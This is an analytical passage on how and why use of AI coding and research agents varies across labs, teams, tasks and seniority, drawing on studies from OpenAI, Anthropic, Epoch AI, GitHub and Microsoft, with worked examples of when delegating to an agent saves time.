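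Google has since changed the policy. In September, 商傳媒's *Google 開放工程師使用 Claude AI 模型整合趨勢挑戰內部自研* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on one by Business Insider, said that all of Google's engineers could now use Claude through Antigravity. Amazon had made a similar change earlier in the year after its employees complained. If access was the main reason DeepMind's engineers used agents more, the gap should now be shrinking, but Google has released no figures that would show whether it is.

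Access explains much less of the difference at OpenAI. No department there has a limit on how much AI it may use, yet lawyers switched to agents about four months after engineers. The likelier reason is that Codex was useful to engineers before it was of much use to lawyers. It began as a command-line tool for writing software, and an engineer can often check its work by running the code.

Compute budgets could also cause differences in AI use between teams, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Google puts quotas on its engineers' use of outside models and keeps Gemini as the main one. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported in May that the company's researchers had to queue for computing power, which its cloud customers also want. A queue for chips can make an agent less useful even to a team with unlimited tokens, because an agent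 that prepares ten experiments a day is of limited help if the team can run only two. But neither the report on quotas nor Bloomberg's compares one team's allowance with another's, and differences in use between OpenAI's departments grew without any cap.

Security rules limit which tools a team may try. Most Google employees could not use Claude Code or Codex because of security concerns, according to a passage on longform.social that appears to come from Bloomberg's April report. A former employee said they could ask for an exception if they showed a business case. This process favours teams whose managers already believe in the tool and will argue for it, so it can widen a gap in use that began as a difference of opinion. Offering Claude inside Antigravity probably eases the security concerns, because engineers then work through software that Google controls.

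A team's code affects how much an agent can do for it. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, citing The Information, reports that Google's internal code differs greatly from the public code on which companies usually train coding agents. Google has therefore been relying more on models trained on its own code, which it can't release. An engineer who works mainly in unusual internal systems may get worse results from an outside model than a colleague who writes standard Python, even if both are equally skilled and keen.

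The same problem exists within a single team. An engineer at Anthropic called it the "cold start problem". They knew a lot about their team's codebase that Claude didn't, and explaining it could take longer than doing the job themselves.

Teams can reduce this burden by writing down what they know. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping a file called AGENTS.md alongside the code, listing naming rules, business logic and known quirks that Codex couldn't infer on its own. The guide says that a properly configured working environment significantly reduces Codex's error rate, though it may take a few attempts to get right. Once one person has done this, the whole team can benefit. Two teams with the same model and equally difficult code may therefore get very different results if only one has written the file.

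Managers can increase AI use directly. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. Google also ranks teams by how much they use Jetski, an internal coding tool, and some teams outside DeepMind must attend AI training. Particle News reports that some staff have AI goals tied to their performance reviews, such as using AI to write code or building tools that speed up their work.

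A team's high place in the Jetski ranking may reflect this pressure more than useful work, as with Amazon's leaderboards. Employees can more easily use pointless work to meet a goal of using more tokens than a goal of building a tool that saves colleagues time, so the wording of the target probably matters as much as the pressure behind it.

People also learn from colleagues who already use the tools well. Yegge blamed Google's position partly on an industry-wide hiring freeze, which he said had lasted more than 18 months. Because few people were changing jobs, he argued, nobody was arriving from more advanced companies to show Google's engineers what they were missing. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that teams with recent recruits used agents more.

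OpenAI's experience is consistent with the idea that example matters. The rapid switch in legal and recruiting coincided with a company-wide push that included training sessions and regular feedback, and staff there often share what they have learned about using AI. Shared methods have spread well beyond engineering. By June, 50.9% of OpenAI's Codex conversations about collaboration, such as coordinating work with colleagues, used at least one skill. But Codex was also improving over the same months, so the published figures can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of a better product. If OpenAI had trained some departments a few months before others, comparing their uptake would have given a rough answer.

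## Which research tasks are handed to AI and which are kept

Colleagues with the same tools, training and managers can differ in how much they use AI because their tasks differ. A researcher who writes code all day has more work to hand to an agent than one who spends the day choosing between projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to measure this using work by Epoch AI. OpenAI borrowed Epoch's list of research tasks, and Anthropic borrowed Epoch's scale for how much of a task AI does.

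### The six phases of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks that economists use to study automation. The database is too coarse for AI research. The first task listed for the job closest to a lab researcher's is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost everything a researcher does. Epoch's list has more than sixty narrower tasks, grouped into six phases. The table shows all six phases of an invented project to improve a model's mathematics by cleaning its training data.

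| Phase | What it covers | Example from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing this project over a rival idea |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a comparison of two small models, one trained on the cleaned data |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the program that removes wrong solutions from the data |
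| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run overnight and restarting it after a crash |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | Working out whether the improvement is real or due to chance |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo that recommends the method for the next large model |

Epoch split a task in two when it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times. It went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage them. Epoch based the list on earlier literature and brainstorming, and expects to have missed some tasks. The list also describes how people do research now, whereas an AI system that shared its results directly with other systems might never need to write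 a memo.

### What OpenAI's researchers give to agents

OpenAI used the six phases to classify the tokens that its researchers' coding agents generated between January and August 2026. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

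Other evidence from OpenAI also suggests that researchers are getting more technical help from AI. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. More reliable infrastructure could also explain these declines, but colleagues told OpenAI that agents are especially good at this kind of troubleshooting.

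The small share for planning is harder to interpret because planning takes few tokens. If an agent writes a 400-token recommendation on which of three experiments to run, then generates 80,000 tokens of code for the one it recommended, planning accounts for about 0.5% of the tokens, even though the agent in effect chose the experiment. The share for monitoring can overstate the agent's contribution, since an agent that checks a healthy training run every few minutes can generate a lot of text overnight without doing much.

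The token counts alone therefore can't prove that people do the planning. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's staff gave a similar account of their own work a year earlier.

### How staff choose what to hand over

In the August 2025 interviews, Anthropic's engineers and researchers described fairly consistent rules for choosing what to give Claude, including that the work should be easy to check. One person found Claude excellent wherever checking the result took little effort compared with producing it. A chart of experimental results is often easy to check, because a researcher who knows the data can see at a glance if something is badly wrong. A subtle change to a training method can be harder to check, because finding out whether it helped could take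 another experiment.

People also preferred to hand over low-stakes work and self-contained work, such as a component with few connections to the rest of a project. One respondent sent "throwaway debug[ging] or research code" straight to Claude but kept design problems and anything conceptually difficult. These preferences all limit the damage from a mistake, because either someone will notice it or it won't spread.

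Staff also delegated tasks because they were dull. On average, they said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. But they often did very short tasks themselves, even dull ones. Explaining the context could take longer than doing the task, and one respondent said they probably wouldn't use Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes.

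The rules can conflict when the work is unfamiliar. Some engineers used Claude mainly outside their own field, where it saved them from learning a tool they would rarely need. Others used it only for familiar work, because they could check the results. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous in a way only an experienced person would notice. How easy a task is to check depends partly on who checks it, so two people following the same rule may make different choices about the same task.

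Trust also grew with experience. One engineer compared his use of Claude to his use of Google Maps, which he first used only for unknown routes and now follows even on his daily commute. He began by asking Claude for code in a language he didn't know, and later used it for languages he knew well. A colleague who started later might still use Claude only for unfamiliar languages, and so use it less for the same work.

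People kept high-level thinking and design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. Design and planning also showed the smallest productivity gains in the survey. By contrast, 55% of respondents used Claude for debugging every day. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, though some may have counted only work that needed no checking, while others may have included work that needed a light check.

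Staff also used Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as extra documentation, small tools and exploratory projects. They estimated that this made up 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for minor annoyances that people usually postpone. How much someone uses AI therefore depends partly on how many optional jobs they can think of, as well as how much of their existing work they can hand over.

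### How the boundary has moved

Many of the interviewees called the boundary a "moving target", and Anthropic's transcripts from February and August 2025 suggest that it did move. Work on new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of Claude Code use, and code design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. The longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

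Staff probably did more of this work with Claude, because they reported using it much more than a year earlier. But these figures, like the team figures, are shares of use, which can rise even when the amount of work doesn't. Their teams may also have changed which jobs they did in Claude Code. Planning a piece of code, such as how the parts of a program should fit together, is also much narrower than deciding what a lab should research.

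By 2026, staff were also giving Claude problems with no clear specification, where the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computer cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

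A Claude model also judged whether each session had succeeded, and it may miss the same mistakes as the model doing the work. The 76% covers only problems that engineers chose to hand over, so if they gave Claude harder problems, the rate could fall even as the model improved. But staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, including on the most complex tasks, which suggests the improvement is real.

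OpenAI's success rates also generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but people still intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention might be a one-line answer to a question or a rescue from a serious mistake, so the figure is a poor measure of how much time people spent helping.

The two companies' success rates are not comparable. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction, while OpenAI's successes can include tasks that a person had to steer. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These probably include much of the work that depends on judgement, since researchers often can't tell quickly whether a research decision was right.

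Claude's most striking results come from work where people have already set the goal and the way to score it. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is a poor guide to how much faster real training could become.

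In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents proposed and ran every experiment. In Epoch's terms, people had handed over most of the work from Design to Analyse. They kept the main decision, what to study, and wrote the scoring rules.

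### Whether AI can choose the next step

Anthropic has also tested a smaller kind of research judgement, the choice of what to try next. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a point where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

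Anthropic used 129 of these moments. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, and bad choices are easier to improve on, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

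The overall result would therefore depend on how often researchers choose badly. If a researcher did so at one moment in ten, and the 64% and 20% applied to her work, the model would have the better suggestion at about 24% of all moments. She would have to choose badly about 68% of the time for the model to have the better suggestion at half of them. Real sessions also contain many middling choices, which neither set represents.

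Hindsight may also bias the judge. A sensible step can lead to a dead end through bad luck, and a judge that knows about the dead end may prefer almost any alternative, which would make the models look better than they are on the first set. On the second set, the judge knows that the researcher's step worked, which could make the models look worse than they are.

The test is more useful for comparing models, since all were tested on the same moments. But with only 129 moments, chance alone could shift each percentage by about eight points in either direction. Mythos Preview probably improved on Opus 4.5, but it is uncertain by how much.

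A researcher deciding how much to delegate doesn't know in advance which of her choices will be bad. If she always followed the model's advice, she would replace many good choices with worse ones. She could instead ask it for a second opinion and make the decision herself. This would use very few tokens, so AI could start to influence research decisions well before planning made up a noticeable share of a lab's AI use.

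### How much of the work Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers its AI research and development as a whole. The index rates tasks on Epoch's scale of automation levels (AL), from 0 to 5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages.

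| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, occasional help, or faster work on parts of a task that a person mostly drives | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
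| AL5, "autonomous" | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |

Anthropic's headline figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Its other main figure, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, is that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. The 64% in the table is the difference between the two, so close collaboration is still much more common than work that Claude leads. Even when Claude "leads", a person still approves the output and may have to step in along the way. Many of OpenAI's successful long tasks with one or two interventions might well count as led by AI under this definition.

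The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. Suppose that in February a quarter of Anthropic's work was just below AL4. A moderately better model could raise all of it to AL4, and the figure would jump by 25 points even though each task had changed only a little.

Epoch calls its rating scale quite subjective, and the difference between "close human direction" and supervision is not always obvious from a Slack thread. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

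Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company, but outside readers may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how large the speedup was.

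The index pools everyone's work, as does the share of code that Claude writes. Claude might therefore lead about a quarter of every researcher's tasks, or nearly all of some researchers' tasks and almost none of the others'. The actual distribution is probably somewhere in between, because the phases differ so much.

### How two equally willing researchers end up with unequal use

Two hypothetical researchers trust AI equally. Each works 40 hours a week and hands the same share of every phase to AI. One builds tests of what new models can do, and the other plans a group's research. The hours in the table are how long the work would take without AI.

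| Phase | Share both hand over | Test builder's hours | Handed over | Planner's hours | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 0% | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Design | 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Build | 80% | 20 | 16.0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Run | 60% | 8 | 4.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Analyse | 40% | 4 | 1.6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Communicate | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Total | | 40 | 23.4 | 40 | 9.6 |

The test builder hands over 58.5% of her work and the planner 24%, though they are equally keen on AI. The gap in spending would be wider, because coding and monitoring take more tokens than help with a memo. If an hour's worth of Build or Run work costs $40 in inference and an hour's worth of anything else costs $5, the test builder uses $845 of inference a week, about four times the planner's $202. That is much less than the twelvefold gap between OpenAI's 90th-percentile user and its median researcher. Differences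 in the mix of tasks could explain part of that gap, but running many agents in parallel or being more willing to use them probably explains some of it too.

A better model could widen or narrow the gap between the test builder and the planner, depending on what it is better at. If both could hand over 95% of Build and 90% of Run, the test builder's share would rise to 72%, while the planner's would reach only 27%. If agents instead became good enough to take on half of Decide and Design, the planner's share would double to 49% and the test builder's would rise to 65%. The test builder's present use is therefore a good guide to the planner's future use only if agents learn to do the planner's kind of work. Success rates on coding tasks are weak evidence of whether they will. The next-step test is more direct evidence, and in it the models seldom did better than researchers who had already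 chosen well.

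## Whether junior or senior staff use AI more, and who gains more

Junior staff could use AI more while senior staff gain more from it. Junior engineers often spend more of the week writing code than their managers do, so they have more work to delegate to an agent. But a manager may be better at explaining a task and noticing when the result is wrong, so each use could be worth more.

Suppose a junior engineer gives an agent 20 tasks a week and saves six minutes on each, or two hours in total. A senior colleague gives it five tasks and saves an hour on each, or five hours in total. The junior engineer uses the agent four times as often, but the senior engineer saves two and a half times as much time. A company that looked only at its usage logs would probably conclude that the junior engineer benefits more.

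### Beginners and veterans on GitHub

Something similar seems to have happened on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the Python code there came from AI. The researchers started with functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One AI model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the human and AI functions apart. Given one of each, it picks out the AI function about 96% of the time.

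Daniotti and colleagues applied the classifier to code from 2019 to 2024. In the United States, programmers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 28%. They reasoned that, other things equal, this would narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior programmers. That follows only if beginners and veterans benefit about equally from each use of AI.

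*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in Science covering 160,097 developers and more than 30 million code contributions, suggests that experienced programmers gain more from AI even though they use it less. Less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced ones in 27%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Output rose by 3.6% overall by the end of 2024, but experienced programmers accounted for all of the gain. They also moved more readily into new areas of software development, according to Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where some of the team work. Early-career developers showed no significant benefit, though they may have had a gain too small for the study to detect.

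Beginners may use AI heavily for reasons other than how much it helps them. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of interns and junior developers, describes AI use as close to compulsory for this group. Some teams set deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI, so newcomers may adopt it before they know enough to judge its output. A junior developer in that position would use AI heavily but gain little from it, though the study can't show how common this is.

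The GitHub result is an imperfect measure of gains. Daniotti and colleagues counted commits, the individual changes a programmer saves to a project. They compared each programmer's output at times of higher and lower AI use, so lasting differences in talent don't distort the result. But a programmer who starts an ambitious new project may use more AI and save more changes, even if AI caused little of the increase. The researchers acknowledge that their design is not ideal for establishing cause and effect.

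Counting commits may also miss what beginners gain. A student who uses AI to finish the same exercise in half the time makes no additional commits. The 2025 version measured experience as years of activity on GitHub, so an engineer who had spent a decade on a company's private code would look like a newcomer when she opened an account. Most lab code is also private, and few lab staff are beginners in the way many new GitHub users are.

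### Company experiments with autocomplete

Experiments inside companies suggest the opposite about who gains more. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials in 2022 and 2023, each giving some developers access before others. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for colleagues to review) a week. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

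Only Microsoft's data, on 1,746 developers, include seniority. By the end of the study period, 79.2% of junior developers there had tried Copilot, compared with 74.4% of senior ones. Junior developers also seemed to gain more, as the table shows. A build is an attempt to turn code into a working program.

| Weekly output | Gain for junior developers | Gain for senior developers | Chance of a gap at least this large if both groups gained equally |
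|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 40% | 7% | 13% |
| Commits | 21% | 16% | 77% |
| Builds | 29% | 13% | 47% |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. The agreement among the three rows adds little evidence, because a developer who writes more code usually produces more commits, builds and pull requests. The results are suggestive, but a strong claim that autocomplete favoured junior staff would need more evidence.

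Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided developers by time at the company. Developers with less than the median tenure at Microsoft increased their output by 27% to 39%, compared with 8% to 13% for those with longer tenure. The longer-tenured developers were also more likely to drop Copilot. The analysis counts developers as users from the first time they use Copilot, even if they later stop, so the smaller gain may partly reflect months when they weren't using it. Junior and senior developers were about equally likely to keep using Copilot, so differences in dropout can't explain the gaps in the table.

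Developers who had completed more pull requests before the experiment were slightly more likely to have tried Copilot by the end of the study period. But those who had completed fewer appeared to gain more from it, at 28% to 33% compared with 14% to 24% for the more productive developers. These differences could be due to chance.

The percentages also cover different shares of junior and senior developers' jobs. Cui and colleagues note that more senior managers do less coding. If a junior developer codes for 30 hours a week and a senior one for ten, a 7% rise in the senior developer's pull requests doesn't measure any change in the non-coding work that fills most of her week. Copilot wouldn't have helped much with that work, but a present-day agent might.

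*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an earlier analysis of Copilot's usage records, also concluded that less experienced developers benefited more. It used the share of suggestions developers accepted as a proxy for productivity and classed those with below-median activity as less experienced, so a senior architect who rarely writes code would count as inexperienced. Acceptance is also a poor measure of output. At Microsoft, junior developers accepted 25.2% of Copilot's suggestions and senior developers 24.7%, a negligible difference compared with the apparent gap in their pull requests.

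The Microsoft and GitHub results may both be right, because they cover different kinds of junior developers. A junior engineer at Microsoft has passed a hiring process, gets tasks from a team and has colleagues who review her code. A newcomer to GitHub may be a student working alone. Autocomplete could help a competent junior more than a senior colleague but hardly help a complete beginner.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Autocomplete accounts for less than a quarter of that total, so the people who gained most from it may not be those who gain most from AI tools today.

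### Years of experience and coding agents

In the largest study of agents by years of experience, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analysed 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations after Cursor released its agent in November 2024. According to a summary of his results, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an additional 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. The pattern held when Sarkar compared people with the same role, sector and seniority, so years of experience seemed to matter as well as job title.

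The 6% is relative to the average, so if a typical developer accepted 50 of every 100 changes, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post on Cursor's own site, Schulz (2025) says the company had expected less experienced developers to use and accept the agent more. The post reports how acceptance varied with experience but not how use did, so it is weak evidence about who uses agents most.

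How often developers accept an agent's code is also a doubtful measure of who gains. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give the agent better instructions, feel more confident about judging its code, or work on better-defined tasks. Better instructions would be an advantage of experience, but if the tasks were easier for an agent, a junior developer might have done just as well with them. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. They are unlikely to be better at checking code, and may have accepted more because their tasks were simpler or their standards lower.

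Sarkar also found that organisations merged 39% more code changes per week after the agent became Cursor's default. This figure comes from comparing 24 organisations that already used Cursor with eight that didn't, so it can't show whether junior or senior developers produced the additional changes.

### Knowledge of the task

Years of experience only roughly indicate what someone knows about a particular job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures that knowledge more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale. The rating was based on how precise the user's instructions were, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user usually corrected Claude or Claude usually corrected the user.

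The rating reflects a person's expertise in the task, regardless of job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must follow and notices when it mishandles an unusual case.

Another classifier judged whether each session achieved what the user wanted. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group.

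| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled session failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. A person with working knowledge of the subject does nearly as well as an expert, so a very senior specialist may have only a small advantage over a competent colleague.

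The gap in verified success may be partly an artefact of the method. The classifier rates someone who asks Claude to run tests as more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of verified success. A novice who got equally good code but never asked for a test would score lower on both expertise and verified success. This problem affects the gap in partial success less, because partial success doesn't require such evidence, though a model still judges it from the same transcript.

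Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions by Claude and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this difference came from the two groups' tasks and the models they used. After Anthropic adjusted for such factors, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

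These figures show who succeeds more often with an agent, not who gains more from having one. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time might have failed every task without Claude. An expert might have completed most of the same tasks alone, so Claude may have saved them only an hour on each. To compare their gains, Anthropic would need to know what each could have done without AI, which it can't learn from transcripts.

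### Whether agents reward different people

One plausible explanation for the mixed results is that autocomplete helped novices more, while agents are more useful to people who can specify and check work. Autocomplete mainly helps people who know what they want but not how to write it. Someone using an agent has to describe the whole job and gets back changes that may affect many files. Sarkar, quoted by LeadDev, says agents may move programming from typing towards "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

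Sarkar's comparison of the two tools is the best evidence for this explanation. Less experienced developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Cursor's autocomplete, while more experienced ones were more likely to accept code from its agent. Both tools belong to the same product, so differences between companies or kinds of programmer are unlikely to explain the reversal. This reversal is in acceptance, however, and nobody has shown a matching one in output.

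Experienced developers also planned a little more before asking for code. With each additional 6.6 years of experience, they were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message first. People who planned first accepted more of the agent's work, but the difference in planning is too small to explain much on its own. Accounts of the study conflict on requests for explanation, with LeadDev reporting that experienced developers asked for more interpretation and Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reporting that they made slightly fewer requests to explain code.

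The GitHub study doesn't fit this explanation well. Its data end in 2024, when agents had barely arrived, yet experienced programmers received all the measurable gains. If autocomplete and chat had mainly helped novices, beginners should have gained at least something. General programming experience doesn't guarantee a gain from newer tools, though. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). But The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* reports that the one participant with over 50 hours of practice in Cursor was 38% faster.

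People who understand a task seem to get better results from an agent, at least up to an intermediate level of understanding. The evidence that autocomplete favoured novices is weaker, consisting mainly of acceptance rates and statistically insignificant differences at one company. Agents may have made an existing advantage of experience larger or easier to see, rather than reversing who benefits.

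Experts' advantage may not last. A better model might prompt a novice for details that an expert would have included at the start, or run tests without being told. Anthropic suggests that a shrinking gap between novices and experts would indicate that models were starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Over the seven months it studied, success rates rose for people in software jobs and for everyone else, but the five-point gap between the two groups in coding sessions stayed about the same.

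### Seniority inside the labs

OpenAI has published some evidence on seniority, mostly about what people use agents for. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's share of the average user's tokens rose at every level of seniority in OpenAI's customer organisations. They inferred seniority from job titles.

Inside OpenAI, non-managers, including senior ones, use a relatively large share of their Codex tokens for engineering operations, which means keeping software and its infrastructure running. Managers and executives use a larger share for collaboration. Among customers, early-career workers and contractors use an especially large share for writing new code, while managers and executives use more of their tokens for documents and other written material.

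Workers at every level use Codex for a mix of technical and organisational tasks, and Johnston and colleagues caution against concluding that junior staff use it for code and senior staff for management. In outside organisations, engineering operations is the largest category of use at most levels. The share of use in each category doesn't show whether managers or their staff use Codex more.

No frontier lab appears to have published how much AI speeds up its own researchers at each level of seniority. Anthropic's 4x estimate and OpenAI's spending figures both combine research staff of all levels. A lab's heaviest users could be new engineers with a lot of code to write, or senior researchers who can define enough good experiments to keep ten agents running.

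Evidence from outside the labs gives some reason to expect seniority to matter less at a lab than on GitHub. Most research staff probably have at least intermediate knowledge of their own field, and Anthropic found only small differences in success above that level. But they also use agents for unfamiliar work, as Anthropic's researchers did to build data displays, and in such work a senior researcher may be close to a novice.

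A senior researcher could succeed less often with an AI agent than a junior colleague who knows far less about their shared field, if she often works outside her expertise. Suppose she is an expert in half of her sessions and a novice in the other half. At Anthropic's rates of verified success, 33% for experts and 15% for novices, she would succeed in 24% of her sessions. If the junior colleague kept to work he knew moderately well, he would succeed in about 28%.

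In sessions that produced code, people whom Anthropic's classifier placed in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Their experience of delegating to people might help them direct agents. They may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

A lab could publish AI use by seniority from its existing logs, but gains would be harder to compare. An engineer who works faster merges more code or runs more experiments, which the logs would show. A research manager might use an agent to read twenty experiment reports before choosing the next project. Even if the better choice saves her team a month, the logs may show no extra output from her.

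## When declining AI is a sound judgement about the task

A skilled person may decline an AI agent for a task because she expects to finish sooner without it. Handing over work takes time too, since she has to explain the task, wait for the agent, check the result and repair any mistakes. The agent saves her time only if:

t(explain) + t(wait) + t(check) + p(fail) × t(repair) < t(self)

Here t(self) is the time she would need to do the task by hand, and p(fail) is the chance that the agent's work needs repair. The comparison leaves out the cost of inference, which hardly matters to someone whose lab doesn't limit her use.

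### The same engineer in familiar and unfamiliar code

Suppose an engineer has two bugs to fix, one in a program she has maintained for years and one in a program she has never opened. The table gives invented times in minutes.

| | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 8 | 5 |
| Waiting | 12 | 12 |
| Checking | 9 | 30 |
| Chance of failure × repair time | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
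| Total with the agent | 35 | 72 |
| By hand | 30 | 180 |

She should fix the familiar bug by hand, which saves five minutes, and give the unfamiliar one to the agent, which saves 108. The agent fails more often on the unfamiliar bug, and she needs longer to check and repair its work, but it is still worth using because she would be so slow alone. In the familiar code, even an agent that never failed would save her only one minute, so an expert who declines AI for her own code may still think highly of it.

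Accounts from working engineers fit this pattern. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey of staff at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Technical staff gave 44 usable descriptions of work they had done in the past month only because they had an agent. Of these, 36% involved an unfamiliar codebase, language or field. One person had fixed a bug in a system whose code they had known nothing about.

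### Waiting while several agents run

In the familiar code, whether the agent saves time depends on whether the engineer can use the 12 minutes she spends waiting for it. The agent's fix takes 23 minutes of her attention, seven fewer than doing it by hand, but if she sits idle during the wait, it is five minutes slower. If she has a second task for another agent, she can explain or check that one while the first agent runs, and she loses no time to waiting.

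Two agents are enough in this example, because each task takes 23 minutes of her attention and only 12 minutes of the agent's running time. A third agent would finish and then sit idle until she was free to check its work.

Switching between tasks takes time. If she needs more than seven minutes per task to remember where she was, working by hand is quicker again. She also needs a second task that doesn't depend on the first, which a researcher trying to explain a single strange result may not have.

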